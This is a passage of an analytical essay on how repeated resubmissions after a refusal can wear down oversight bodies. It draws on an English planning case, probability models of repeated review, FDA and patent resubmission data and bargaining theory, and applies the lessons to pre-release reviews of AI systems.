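# Asking again after a refusal: how oversight bodies lose ground to repeated proposals, and what rules would protect AI deployment reviews

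## What a refusal settles and what it leaves open

A council in England may decline to consider a planning application that repeats an earlier, unsuccessful one. In *R (Harrison) v Richmond Upon Thames London Borough Council* (2013), the High Court quotes the government circular that told councils to use this power only if they believed the applicant was trying to "wear down opposition" by applying repeatedly. The government's current guidance, *Making an application*, gives the power the same purpose.

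The problem also arises outside planning. Universities, hospitals, drug regulators and, more recently, AI developers all have reviewers who must approve projects, and applicants can usually ask again after a refusal. Sometimes they do so because the refusal was a mistake or the project has improved, but sometimes the answer changes even though nothing is better. These cases are hard to tell apart, and the distinction matters most when a wrong approval is difficult to reverse.

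An oversight body is a person or group whose approval a proposal needs before it can proceed, such as a planning committee or a research ethics board. The proposer is the person or organization seeking approval. A refusal is the body's decision not to approve the proposal, which leaves the status quo in force. A resubmission is any later request for the same thing or something closely similar. Relitigation is a resubmission that seeks a different answer without meeting the grounds of the refusal. The term does not imply wrongdoing, since a proposer who relitigates may be sincere, and may even be right if the body's grounds were bad.

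A refusal without reasons settles only that the proposal may not go ahead as it stood and on the evidence then available. A good refusal also explains why. In England, according to the government's guidance *Determining a planning application*, a refusal notice must state the full reasons "clearly and precisely" and specify the relevant planning policies. Anyone can then check whether a later version addresses those reasons, which is impossible if the body gave none.

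A refusal leaves open how the body will answer next time. The same guidance requires councillors to approach each decision with an open mind and be ready to change their initial view in light of the arguments and evidence. That rule is sound for anyone who makes judgments, but it also gives repeated proposals a chance of success, because a body that must stay open to persuasion cannot promise to refuse again.

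### Appeal, reconsideration and new application

A proposer who is refused can seek a different decision in several ways. In an appeal, a higher body reviews the decision, while in a reconsideration, the original body does. A new application starts the process over with a new file and often a changed plan. The Harrison case includes all three, so this section covers it in detail.

Henry Harrison had a wharf on Eel Pie Island, in the Thames at Twickenham. From 1999 to 2006 he lived on *Liquid Sky*, a Dutch-barge-style boat moored there. He then commissioned a much larger, two-story boat, *GB Vision*, which eventually took over the mooring as a home. The council served a notice ordering its removal, and Harrison appealed. The law treats such an appeal as including a request for permission, so losing it amounts to a refusal. A planning inspector held a four-day inquiry in 2011 and dismissed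 the appeal because another permanent, static houseboat at that spot would leave less room for the boat traffic that gave the waterfront its working character. That reason applied well beyond *GB Vision* itself.

In April 2012 Harrison filed a new application. This time he wanted to moor *Liquid Sky* or a similar boat, and he offered to accept a condition limiting the mooring to single-story boats. He enclosed a report by heritage consultants who disagreed with the inspector about the waterfront. A team leader at the council declined to consider the application. After Harrison's planning consultant protested, a more senior officer reconsidered the team leader's decision and upheld it, writing that the matter "remains one of principle".

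Harrison then went to court, which is something different again. On judicial review a court asks whether a public body decided lawfully and stays out of whether it decided well. The deputy judge, Nicholas Paines, wrote that he was neither qualified nor equipped to form a view on the planning merits. He nevertheless set the council's decision aside, for a reason that comes up below. (Even getting into court took two attempts. One judge refused Harrison permission to bring the claim in October 2012, and another granted it the following February after hearing the parties.)

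These routes differ in what the proposer has to show. In an appeal or a reconsideration, the proposer generally has to argue that something was wrong with the first decision. A new application does not require this, and the old refusal becomes one consideration among others. The High Court accepted that an inspector's decision on a question of policy has "some weight" when the question comes up again, but it does not predetermine the answer. A proposer with a weak case against the first decision may therefore do better to apply again than to appeal.

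### One yes against several noes

A refusal usually leaves the proposer free to return. The English guidance states that a developer can apply again for something a council has refused. The High Court described even the power to turn away repeat applications as imposing a moratorium, after which the applicant can try again.

An approval is harder to reverse than a refusal because people act on it. They build, hire, move in and sign contracts, so by the time anyone regrets the decision, reversing it means taking away something people already have.

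A situation can become hard to reverse in this way even without an approval. In 2013 a council enforcement officer told a correspondent that the council could not control how many houseboats moored at the boatyard next to Harrison's, because the pontoon was lawful and houseboats had used it continuously for more than ten years. The council's lawyers later qualified this, saying that the officer's view covered the pontoon and not people living on the boats. Harrison had also argued ten years' continuous use before the inspector. He failed because *GB Vision* had been used as an office in 2006, which interrupted the period, and he could not establish an earlier ten-year period. The waterfront had been losing its boatyards, and the deputy judge observed that the planners had to choose between resisting further losses and treating the decline as a "fait accompli".

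So the oversight body has to refuse a proposal every time to block it, because one approval lets it go ahead even after several refusals. An approval is much less often followed by a refusal, because a proposer who has approval does not ask the body to reconsider, and the people who want it to reconsider can seldom put the question on the agenda.

This asymmetry is stronger in some cases than in others. A permit may expire after a year, or come with conditions and a power to revoke it. A company can switch off an AI model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) thousands of people have downloaded. Refusals can also do lasting harm. A small firm may run out of money before its second hearing, and approving a drug three years later does not help the patients who needed it sooner.

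### A repaired proposal or a tired reviewer

Suppose an oversight body refuses a plan in March, refuses it again in June and approves it in October. The proposer may have fixed the plan's faults, or the reviewers may have given up. The minutes may look much the same either way, with a revised document, a discussion and a vote. Even the reviewers may not know which happened, since people who are tired of objecting can easily feel that they have been persuaded.

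In a 2006 case that the High Court quotes, Mr Justice Collins wrote that a planning authority "bombarded again and again with similar applications may simply get fed up" with refusing, and that some people might change their minds as a result. In England, a council must give its reasons when it refuses an application, but *Determining a planning application* notes that the decision notice no longer has to give reasons for an approval, though the supporting paperwork should show how the council reached its decision. The notice that reverses a refusal can therefore contain less explanation than the refusal did, even though an outsider would most want an explanation there.

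A proposer who leaves an objection unaddressed is not necessarily trying to wear the reviewer down. Richmond's officers more or less judged intent from the fact that the new application did nothing about the inspector's objection to houseboats as such. They took this as enough to show that it was the sort of repeat application the power exists to stop. The High Court rejected that inference, which is why the council lost. The deputy judge wrote that genuine repair and deliberate wearing-down are "opposite ends of the spectrum", with other cases in between. One is the applicant who, like Harrison, thinks the objection is mistaken and argues the point.

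The judgment did not decide whether Harrison was trying to wear anyone down. He and his consultant had sworn that they were not, and his barrister asked the court to find no evidence that they were, fearing that the council would otherwise reach the same conclusion again in better-chosen words. The deputy judge did suggest to the council's barrister that his clients would have to think "really very carefully" before making that accusation. A four-day inquiry, a long correspondence and a court hearing had failed to establish one man's motive, and the motives of an organization with several departments and a changing staff will be no easier to establish.

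### What changed between the two requests

It is easier to determine what changed between the refused request and the next one than to determine the proposer's motive. The proposal, the evidence, the standard that the body applies or the reviewer may have changed, or nothing may have changed except the number of times the proposer has asked.

In Harrison, the new proposal was for a smaller boat of a traditional type, with a height limit on offer. But the inspector had objected to any static houseboat at the mooring, and had already said that modifying *GB Vision* would not help because a residential boat would still be there. The changes did not address that objection. The High Court reasoned in much the same way when it held that the council could treat the two applications as substantially the same, since a new application that keeps the feature that led to the old one's refusal is similar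 in a relevant respect. The test is whether the changes address the ground of refusal, and other alterations count for little, however many there are.

There was also more evidence. The heritage report listed five boatyards or workshops before a fire in 1996 and only one commercial boatyard of any significant size now, and its author thought *Liquid Sky* would do no discernible harm. But the inspector had already heard argument about how far the waterfront had changed, and the deputy judge thought the council could reasonably regard the extra detail as insignificant. He was firmer that the council did not have to treat a favorable opinion from the applicant's own consultant as a significant change, because any applicant could then get round the rule by commissioning one.

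Nobody argued that the standard had changed in any way that mattered. The council had adopted a new development plan document since the inspector's decision, but Harrison's side did not rely on it. When a standard does change, approving a proposal that was refused before can be entirely proper, and the question is then who changed the standard and why.

A change of reviewer is a difficult case. The objection in principle came from the inspector, and as far as the deputy judge could tell, nobody had raised it about the island before. He had seen no evidence that the council had opposed traditional houseboats there before it acted against *GB Vision*. If the council had agreed to consider the new application, different people would have judged the same mooring, quite possibly more favorably. Their approval might have shown that reviewers differ, but very little about the merits of houseboats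 there. Hartlepool Borough Council's *Planning Code of Practice*, summarizing cases before the ombudsman who investigates complaints against English councils, counts it as maladministration for a planning authority to approve what it previously refused if the planning circumstances have not changed significantly.

If a body gives a different answer when the proposal, the evidence, the standard and the reviewer are all the same, the obvious explanation is the number of times it was asked. The body may also have decided that its first answer was wrong, and sometimes it should, but then it ought to be able to say what was wrong with it. If it cannot, it seems fair to suspect that it got tired.

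Applying the test takes judgment, because several things usually change at once, as they did on Eel Pie Island, and someone has to work out which of them determined the decision. The proposer also chooses many of the changes and can make the irrelevant ones stand out.

### Who reviews an AI system before its release

In a deployment review, a developer, an evaluator or a government decides whether an AI system may be released to the public or used inside the company that built it. Developers do much of this work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers twelve companies that have published plans for managing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The committee can delay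 a major release until safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI's 2025 update on its voluntary commitments. Outside evaluators also test models. Until recently they often saw only the final version, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes an arrangement under which four such organizations, including Apollo, now work inside the company. AI companies have also agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of December 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The White House's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for a voluntary scheme in which US officials can have access to certain powerful models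 for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release them to other trusted partners.

Few of these reviewers are oversight bodies in the sense defined above, because a release can go ahead without their approval. The executive order expressly does not authorize any compulsory license or preclearance. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the power to refuse a release belongs to the leadership and the board's committee, which are part of the organization that wants the release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses AI companies' safety practices, urged OpenAI to end its leadership's ability to override the advisory group and Google DeepMind to establish clear decision-making authority.

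Outsiders also have less information than Harrison's neighbors did. They can't tell whether a standard changed between two requests unless they can read it, and as of September 10, 2026, the White House had not published the voluntary testing framework it finalized in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

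## When asking again corrects an error and when it creates one

An oversight body makes a false approval (a Type I error) when it lets through a proposal that fails its own standard, and a false refusal (a Type II error) when it turns away one that meets that standard. A resubmission lets the body correct a false refusal, but also gives it another chance to make a false approval. Which happens more often depends mostly on what the proposer did between the two requests.

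### The arithmetic of repeated review

Suppose a bad proposal has probability p of passing any one review, and so probability 1 − p of failing it. If the reviewers' errors are independent, so that a mistake in one review makes a mistake in the next neither more nor less likely, the proposal fails all of n reviews with probability (1 − p)^n. It therefore passes at least one of them with probability

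1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 10% in every review, that comes to 19% after two reviews, 27% after three, 41% after five and 65% after ten, even though the reviewers get no worse.

The same formula applies to good proposals. If a good proposal has an 80% chance of passing a single review, it has a 96% chance of passing at least one of two reviews and a 99% chance of passing at least one of three. Repetition therefore helps both good and bad proposals, and it should be judged by the mix it lets through.

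Suppose half of 1,000 proposals are bad. Bad proposals pass a review 10% of the time and good ones 80%. Proposers resubmit every refused proposal unchanged.

| Round | Bad proposals heard | Good proposals heard | Bad ones approved | Good ones approved | Bad share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 400 | 11% |
| 2 | 450 | 100 | 45 | 80 | 36% |
| 3 | 405 | 20 | 40.5 | 16 | 72% |

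The reviewers apply the same standard with the same skill in every round, but the pool of proposals gets worse. Most good proposals pass in the first round and leave the pool, while most bad ones stay. By the third round, 95% of the proposals they review are bad, so even a fairly good test gives poor results.

The value of a second hearing depends on how much harm a bad approval does. The second round adds 80 good approvals and 45 bad ones, and the third adds 16 good and about 40 bad. If one bad approval does about as much harm as one good approval does good, the second round does more good than harm, but the third does not. If a bad approval does twice that much harm, even the second round does more harm than good.

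Suppose instead that proposers repair half of the 450 refused bad proposals to meet the standard before resubmitting them. Reviewers in the second round then see 325 good proposals and 225 bad ones. They approve 260 of the good and about 22 of the bad, so the bad share of approvals is 8%, lower than in the first round. Without repairs it was 36%, and the repairs account for the whole difference, because the reviewers and the number of requests are the same in both cases. The break-even repair rate in this example is about 39%, at which the second-round pool is half good and half bad, as it was in the first round.

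But proposers can also learn from a refusal how to get a bad proposal approved without fixing it. Suppose nobody repairs a bad proposal, but the refusal letters show proposers which passages to reword, and rewording raises a bad proposal's chance of passing from 10% to 30%. The second round then approves 135 bad proposals and 80 good ones, so 63% of its approvals are bad, a larger share than if the proposers had changed nothing.

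### When reviewers repeat their mistakes

In practice, repeated reviews of the same proposal are seldom independent. A committee that spotted a flaw will probably remember it, and a committee whose methods could not detect the flaw the first time will miss it again. If errors were perfectly correlated, every review of a bad proposal would reach the same result, so its chance of approval would stay at 10% however often the proposer asked.

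Most cases fall in between. Suppose one bad proposal in ten is deceptive and passes 55% of the time, while the other nine pass only 5% of the time. The average is still 10%, but the chance of passing at least once is 22% after three reviews and 30% after five. If every bad proposal had a 10% chance at each review, those figures would be 27% and 41%. The chance grows more slowly here because the deceptive proposals tend to pass early, leaving mostly proposals that reviewers recognize as bad.

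So the formula overstates the danger when the same people review the same proposal with the same methods. But this correlation also makes asking again less likely to correct an error, because a committee that misunderstood a good proposal once may well misunderstand it again.

Mr Justice Collins worried that planning authorities get fed up, which would make p rise from one round to the next. The risk is then greater than under independence with a constant p. If a bad proposal's chance of approval goes from 10% to 15% to 20% as the reviewers tire, it has a 39% chance of getting through within three rounds. A new reviewer who doesn't know about the earlier refusals makes the errors closer to independent.

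In the example without repairs, 82% of the proposals in the second round are bad, compared with 50% in the first, so an earlier refusal is evidence against a proposal that comes back unchanged. Reviewers who know about the refusal but ignore it in order to be fair lose that evidence. They can keep an open mind and still demand more from a proposal that has been refused before.

### Error budgets

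Medical statisticians met a version of this problem in trials where investigators check the results before the trial ends. Suppose a drug does nothing, and the investigators test its effect at the conventional 5% level at five evenly spaced points, declaring success at the first positive result. Their chance of a false positive is about 14%. It would be 23% if the five tests were independent, but each test reuses the data from earlier tests, so the errors are correlated.

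The remedy is to set a total false-positive allowance, sometimes called an error budget, before the trial starts and split it over the planned looks. For three looks and a total of 5%, the statistician Stuart Pocock's scheme uses a threshold of about 2.2% at each look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's scheme makes the early thresholds extremely strict and keeps most of the allowance for the final look.

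An oversight body could do the same. To hold a bad proposal's total chance of approval at 10% over three independent rounds, it would have to cut the chance in each round to just under 3.5%, since 0.9655 cubed is about 0.90. It can do that only by raising its standard for approval, which will also make some good proposals fail.

How many good proposals pass a stricter review depends on how well the reviewers can tell good proposals from bad ones. Suppose they score each proposal, and the scores of good and bad proposals follow two bell curves of equal width. The pass rates of 80% for good proposals and 10% for bad ones fix the distance between the curves. If the body raises the pass mark until only 3.45% of bad proposals pass, about 62% of good ones still do. Over three rounds, 95% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones pass at least once. A single review at the old pass mark approves the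 same share of bad proposals but only 80% of good ones. The extra accuracy comes from reviewing three times, so it shrinks if the reviewers repeat their mistakes. More good proposals also have to wait for a second or third review.

A review body can allow unlimited rounds and still limit its total chance of wrongly approving a proposal if it lowers the chance it accepts in each round. Accepting 5% in the first round, 2.5% in the second, 1.25% in the third and so on keeps the total below 10%, however many rounds there are.

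The analogy with trials is imperfect. A statistician can calculate a test's false-positive rate, but most committees don't know their p. A trial also tests the same drug throughout, while a proposal may change between hearings, so the body has to decide whether a resubmission draws on the old budget or gets a new one. If the author has fixed the fault, the proposal is in substance a new one, and it would be unfair to count the earlier failures against it. But if any change earned a new budget, it would no longer limit anything. The statistics can't settle this, so the body still has to examine whether the changes address the reason for refusal.

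### Proposers who choose whether to return

In the worked example every refused proposal comes back, but real proposers decide for themselves whether to return, and they usually know more about their proposals than the reviewers do. Their decisions can lower or raise the share of bad proposals among second-round approvals. If all of the refused good proposals return but only a third of the bad ones do, that share falls from 36% to 16%, even without any repairs. If all of the bad ones return but half of the good ones have given up, say because their backers ran out of money, it rises to 53%.

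*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models a firm deciding whether and when to submit a product to a regulator. Both are unsure how good the product is, but the firm initially knows more. The firm can run up to two experiments, which cost money and whose results are public. At each stage it can pay a further cost to submit the product, or withdraw it. The regulator wants higher quality than the firm would settle for. It decides only once, so the model doesn't cover resubmission after a refusal.

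Firms with the most favorable private information and early results tend to submit soonest, while the others test further or withdraw. The regulator can deter firms from submitting the worst products by sometimes rejecting applications that look acceptable. But it cannot reliably separate products just above its minimum quality from those just below, and the average quality of the products it approves is often exactly that minimum.

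In the model, a higher cost of submission, such as the application fee that is often proposed, makes a bad product more likely to pass once the firm has submitted it. A firm that pays a lot to apply presumably thinks well of its product, so the regulator trusts the application more and refuses fewer products, good ones as well as bad. The effect of testing costs depends on how long firms test before submitting. After little testing, false approvals are more common among firms with low testing costs, which are probably the larger ones. After long testing, they are more common among firms with high testing costs, because a small firm that has kept paying for expensive tests looks convincing.

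Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, do allow for a return. In their model a company pays for research, the results are public as they arrive, and the company and the reviewer share a belief q, the probability that the product is good. The company profits from approval whether or not the product is any good. If the reviewer gains G from approving a good product and loses L from approving a bad one, approving on the spot breaks even when

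qG = (1 − q)L

If the loss is four times the gain, for example, the break-even belief is 80%. The model compares three sets of rules.

If the company may ask only once, it researches until the belief reaches exactly 80%, then stops and asks. The reviewer can only approve or reject, and approves. If research were free, delay did no harm and the belief started at 50%, the company would win approval for all of the good products and a quarter of the bad ones, so one approval in five would be bad.

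If a company can do more research after a rejection and apply again, the reviewer doesn't have to settle for the first evidence it sees, so it requires stronger evidence. This leads to fewer false approvals than if the company could apply only once. But the stricter standard also makes the company give up sooner when early results are disappointing, so more good products are never approved.

The last possibility is that the reviewer commits to a standard before the research starts. The best standard to commit to usually lies between the other two, because a somewhat lower bar keeps the company researching for longer. The rates of both kinds of error usually lie in between as well. Both sides do at least as well as when the company can return and nobody has fixed a standard. But once the evidence is in, the reviewer would rather ask for a bit more, so the commitment has to bind the reviewer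 as well as the company.

This is compatible with the repeated-review formula, in which the right to return increases false approvals, because the two differ in what the proposer brings back. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the reviewer never tires, forgets or misreads anything, and the shared belief changes only when new results arrive, so asking again with the same evidence would achieve nothing. In the formula, the evidence stays the same and the proposer benefits from the chance that the next reviewer will make a mistake. The right to return can therefore make an oversight body more demanding when proposers bring new evidence, but it makes the body more error-prone when they bring only the old evidence.

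The standard fixed in advance gives the highest total benefit when research is cheap and delay does little harm. When research is expensive enough or delay is harmful enough, the single request does best, even though its bar is the lowest. The total includes only the payoffs of the company and the reviewer, so harm to outsiders counts only if the reviewer takes it into account. That is a serious omission wherever outsiders would bear most of the damage.

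Lowering a standard over time can be part of a sensible plan. Henry and Ottaviani describe a 2017 result by McClellan on standards that may depend on how the research has gone. The reviewer's best policy is to lower the standard gradually after disappointing results, so that the company does not give up, but never below the break-even point. Unlike a committee that drops an objection because it is tired of repeating it, the reviewer in that model adopts the policy at the start and knows how far the standard can fall.

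### New drugs in the United States

US drug approval is a good place to look for these effects because companies often resubmit rejected applications and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps records. When the agency declines to approve an application, it sends the company a complete response letter listing the deficiencies. The company can then address them and resubmit.

*Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) examines the FDA's files on 302 drugs whose active ingredients were new to the US market and whose makers first applied between October 2000 and September 2012. The agency approved 151 of them in the first review cycle. Companies resubmitted 87 of the other 151 by the middle of 2013, and the agency approved 71 of those (55 in the second cycle, 13 in the third and 3 later). In total, it approved 222 drugs,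 or 73.5%. For the 71 approved after resubmission, the median delay after the first refusal was 435 days.

If nothing changed between rounds and every refused application returned, the approval rate should fall as the pool gets worse. In the worked example, it falls from 45% in the first round to 23% in the second and 13% in the third. At the FDA, it rose from 50% in the first cycle to 63% of the resubmitted drugs in the second, so the agency was not simply reviewing the same applications again with the same chance of error. Companies may have fixed their applications, or the weakest applications may not have been resubmitted (64 of the refused drugs did not return during the study). The approval rates also don't rule out that reviewers relented.

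The reasons for refusal help separate these explanations. Sacks and colleagues sorted the deficiencies into efficacy, safety, manufacturing and labeling. They report the eventual approval rates for drugs with only efficacy problems and for drugs with only safety problems. The other two rows below are calculated from their counts.

| Ground of first refusal | Drugs refused | Eventually approved | Share |
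|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy only | 48 | 15 | 31% |
| Efficacy and safety | 41 | 13 | 32% |
| Safety only | 39 | 24 | 62% |
| Manufacturing or labeling only | 23 | 19 | 83% |

The order is roughly what one would expect if approval depended on whether the company could fix the problem. A company can improve its factory or rewrite a label, and it can often address a safety concern with warnings and restrictions on use. It can do much less about a drug that does not work well enough. In trials of 11 of the refused drugs, more patients died on the new drug than on the comparison treatment, and the FDA approved none of them during the study period. If persistence alone were enough, the reason for refusal should matter much less.

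The evidence has limits. The study relied on the judgment of experienced FDA reviewers to classify the reasons for refusal, and it acknowledges that an aggregate analysis cannot capture the subtleties of these decisions. Companies whose drugs had efficacy problems may also have been more likely to give up, which would produce some of the same pattern even if the FDA treated all returning companies alike. And some refusals were about missing information, so a later approval need not mean that the drug had changed or that the refusal was a mistake.

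Resubmission is still an ordinary route to approval. According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, the agency approved 140 original applications that year, 36 of them (26%) on resubmission. The FDA aims to review simpler resubmissions within two months and the rest within six. Of the 36 approvals, 29 were in the six-month class, which suggests that most of these companies had submitted changes that took substantial work to review.

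First-cycle approval is more common now than in the older study by Sacks and colleagues. Among applications the agency received in fiscal year 2024, the preliminary rates were 76% for priority applications, which get a faster review, and 68% for standard ones, compared with 68% and 40% in the older study. The comparison is rough because the newer figures cover a broader range of products, including biologics and drugs with familiar ingredients. The rate for standard applications also ranged from 50% to 68% over the ten years to 2024.

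RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reported that 85% of the novel drugs approved in 2025 had passed in the first cycle. That percentage covers only approved drugs, so it doesn't show how many applications failed. According to the FDA, its drug center also sent 19 complete response letters for 18 novel drugs in 2025, so at least one drug received more than one letter that year.

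None of this shows how many approvals were wrong, and that number depends heavily on what counts as a wrong approval. Sacks and colleagues note that companies withdrew only one of the approved drugs in their study over a safety concern, the painkiller valdecoxib, which is fewer than one in 200. Carpenter and Ting, using other samples, found that 6.1% of 1,071 drugs left the market in at least one highly developed country after FDA approval. They also used a government audit of drugs approved between 1976 and 1985, half of which later needed serious label changes.

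Each of these measures is flawed. Withdrawals include only the most visible failures. A label change may reflect a rare side effect that no reasonable trial would have found. The approval was then right on the evidence available at the time. Carpenter and Ting also looked at drugs that never entered five or more developed countries, but they point out that a company may stay out of a market for commercial reasons.

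They tested their model with these measures and found fairly consistent support for its odder prediction, that among larger firms with long development times, more experience goes with fewer false approvals. The prediction for short development times held only in some subsamples. They also found some evidence that false approvals became less common when the FDA sped up its reviews in the 1990s, but this evidence was only a change over time, which better technology for detecting hazards could explain.

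False refusals are even harder to count. Carpenter and Ting left them out of their statistics because a good drug that regulators rejected everywhere leaves no record of the benefit it would have had.

Neither of these studies compares drugs approved at the first attempt with drugs approved after a refusal to see which group did worse on the market. That comparison would show whether the FDA's second round is closer to the 8% or the 36% in the worked example. The pattern by ground of refusal is indirect evidence for the lower figure. The FDA began publishing batches of its complete response letters in July 2025, and IntuitionLabs' *FDA Complete Response Letter Database* (2026) covers 458 of them. Outsiders can now compare a letter with the later approval and at least ask whether the company dealt with the agency's objections.

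### Patents and the refusal that is never final

The US patent system gives applicants a much freer right to return. After an examiner at the Patent and Trademark Office issues a "final rejection", the applicant can pay a fee to continue the examination, or file a continuation. A continuation is a new application that relies on the original description of the invention and keeps the original filing date, but usually makes different claims about what the patent should cover. Mark Lemley and Kimberly Moore pointed out in *Ending Abuse of Patent Continuations* (2004) that the office can therefore never finally reject anything. They argued that some applicants use this to wear examiners down.

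Michael Carley, Deepak Hegde and Alan Marco measured how much difference continuations make in *What Is the Probability of Receiving a U.S. Patent?* (2015). They followed 2.15 million new applications filed between 1996 and mid-2005. Examiners allowed only 11.4% at the first decision. Including those allowed after further exchanges with applicants, 55.8% became patents without a continuation that created a related application. The figure rises to 71.2% when patents from such continuations are included.

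The 15-point difference reflects more than persistence. Applicants commonly narrow their claims in response to objections, and a narrower claim may deserve a patent where the broad one did not. A family of applications also counts as a success if any member produces a patent, even one that covers far less than the applicant first asked for. Grant rates also don't show how many patents were invalid. Court rulings don't settle that either, because most patents never come before a court and those that do are not typical.

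Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman came closer to the question of wrong approvals in *Does the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Grant Too Many Bad Patents?* (2015). They reasoned that an office with a large backlog has an incentive to grant applications, because rejected ones may come back and take up examiners' time again. The incentive is strongest in fields where applicants habitually refile. They found that the office did lean towards granting, and most strongly in those fields. These comparisons between groups of applications are evidence of a bias, but they do not identify which patents the office should have refused. Even so, the prospect of resubmission appears to raise p before anyone has resubmitted, an effect that the simple formula leaves out.

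In 2007 the office tried to limit how often applicants could return. Its new rule let an applicant file two continuations and one request for continued examination without giving a reason. Anyone who wanted more would have to show why they could not have submitted the new amendment, argument or evidence earlier. A federal court blocked the rule the day before it was due to take effect, and the office withdrew it after two years of litigation.

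The US Patent and Trademark Office has since relied on fees. Its January 2025 schedule charges large applicants $1,500 for a first request for continued examination and $2,860 for each later one. It also adds $2,700 to a continuation filed more than six years after the earliest filing date it relies on, or $4,000 after nine years. These fees may discourage applicants who expect little from another attempt, but they are small compared with the value of an important patent, and an applicant who pays them need not show that anything has changed.

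## What a proposer gains by choosing the next proposal

The calculations above treat every proposal as either good or bad. Most proposals can also be larger or smaller, and the proposer usually decides which version the oversight body votes on. Political scientists call whoever makes that choice the agenda-setter. Choosing the version benefits the proposer even when the reviewer never makes a mistake, and being able to ask again can increase or reduce that benefit.

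### A single offer

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal set out the standard model in 1978. The possible decisions lie on a line, with the status quo at 0 and the proposer's ideal at 1. The reviewer's ideal is a point v between 0 and 1, and the reviewer likes a decision less the further it is from v. The proposer makes one offer, which the reviewer can accept or refuse but not amend. Refusing keeps the status quo, so the reviewer accepts any offer from 0 to 2v, because all of these are at least as close to v as 0 is.

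Suppose a school board wants to raise spending by 10%, voters would choose 3% if they could write the proposal themselves, and spending stays the same if they vote no. On a scale where 10% is 1, v is 0.3, so the board can ask for 0.6, a 6% rise. Voters are no better off with 6% than under the status quo, because both are three points from what they want. The model assumes they accept when they are indifferent, but a cautious board could ask for 5.9%.

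A worse status quo lets the board ask for more. If a defeated budget means a 2% cut, the status quo is five points below what voters want, and they will accept anything up to five points above what they want, or 8%. In general, if the status quo s is below the reviewer's ideal v, the most the reviewer will accept is 2v − s. The proposer therefore gains from anything that makes refusal worse for the reviewer, or merely makes it look worse. If the status quo is already above the reviewer's ideal, the proposer gets nothing, because the reviewer refuses any further increase.

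In this version of the model, the reviewer never refuses, because the proposer knows v and asks for exactly as much as the reviewer will accept. A second request would therefore add nothing. Repetition matters when the proposer is unsure of the reviewer's limit.

### Softening the offer

Suppose the board does not know whether the reviewer is cautious, with an ideal of 4%, or generous, with an ideal of 7.5%. A refusal leaves spending unchanged. A cautious reviewer would accept up to 8%, and a generous one would accept the full 10% if the only alternative were no rise.

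The board might ask for 10% and come down to 8% if the reviewer refuses. But a generous reviewer who expects this will refuse 10%, because refusing once brings the request down to 8%, which is closer to the 7.5% they prefer. The board then gets 8% from either kind of reviewer, so it gains nothing by asking for 10% first.

The economist Ronald Coase made a similar argument in 1972 about a monopolist that sells a durable product. The seller wants to charge eager customers a high price, then cut it for everyone else. Customers who expect the cut will wait for it, and if they are patient enough, the seller can't charge much more than the least eager customer would pay. A promise never to cut the price would solve the problem, but nobody would believe it. By the same reasoning, a proposer is weaker if it can always come back, because it has to keep softening its offers.

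Reviewers sometimes refuse a proposal hoping for a better one. When President Obama vetoed the bill H.R. 1777 in 2016, he promised to sign a revised version that addressed his concerns.

### Leapfrogging

A proposer can sometimes escape this pressure by making the small offer first, as Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023) showed in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*. They call this leapfrogging.

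In the example, the board would like to offer the reviewer a choice between 5% and 10%. Both are 2.5 points from a generous reviewer's ideal, so that reviewer would accept 10%, while a cautious one would take 5%. The board can't get this result by asking for 10% first. After a refusal, it would conclude that the reviewer was cautious and ask for 8%, which a cautious reviewer also accepts. A generous reviewer would expect this and refuse 10%, because 8% is closer to its ideal.

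So the board starts with 5%, or very slightly less to allow for delay. A cautious reviewer accepts, because the next offer would be 10%, which it likes less than no rise. A generous reviewer finds 5% too small and refuses. The board learns from the refusal that the reviewer is generous, so it asks for 10% and keeps asking. It has no reason to ask for less, because a reviewer who needed a lower offer would already have accepted 5%. The generous reviewer knows this and accepts 10%.

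If the reviewer has a 70% chance of being generous, the board gets an average rise of about 8.5% this way, compared with 8% from the offer that both kinds would accept. The two plans do equally well at 60%, and below that the board does better with the 8% offer. When the reviewer is very likely to be generous, the board asks for 10% first and tries leapfrogging only some of the time after a refusal.

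Leapfrogging works only with a reviewer who can find an offer too small. It doesn't work for Coase's monopolist because no customer refuses a price for being too low.

The main theorem extends the idea to a reviewer whose ideal could be anywhere in a range. If both sides are patient, the proposer can do almost as well as it would by committing in advance to a whole sequence of offers. The theorem assumes that the reviewer's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the outcome's distance from its ideal, and that this ideal is never beyond the proposer's. It also assumes that a proposer able to commit would do best by letting the reviewer choose any point above some minimum or keep the status quo. This last condition holds under many common assumptions about what the reviewer might want.

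The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. Under plausible conditions, the same model also has an equilibrium (a pattern of behavior that neither side gains by abandoning) in which the proposer softens its offers quickly and the reviewer gets roughly its ideal. Which outcome occurs depends on what each side expects of the other, which Ali, Kartik and Kleiner interpret as a matter of norms. Where the norm favors the reviewer, a proposer with many chances can do worse than one who can make only a single, final offer. An oversight body may therefore benefit from a reputation for waiting until the offer is good enough.

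Leapfrogging probably has limited application to safety reviews. If an ethics board refuses a trial because it is too small to answer its research question, the investigators could reasonably return with a larger one. But a reviewer who thinks a product is unsafe at any scale won't accept a large release after refusing a small one. The model also assumes that proposals end with the first acceptance, whereas a proposer who wins a modest approval can often return for more.

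### A series of votes by a committee

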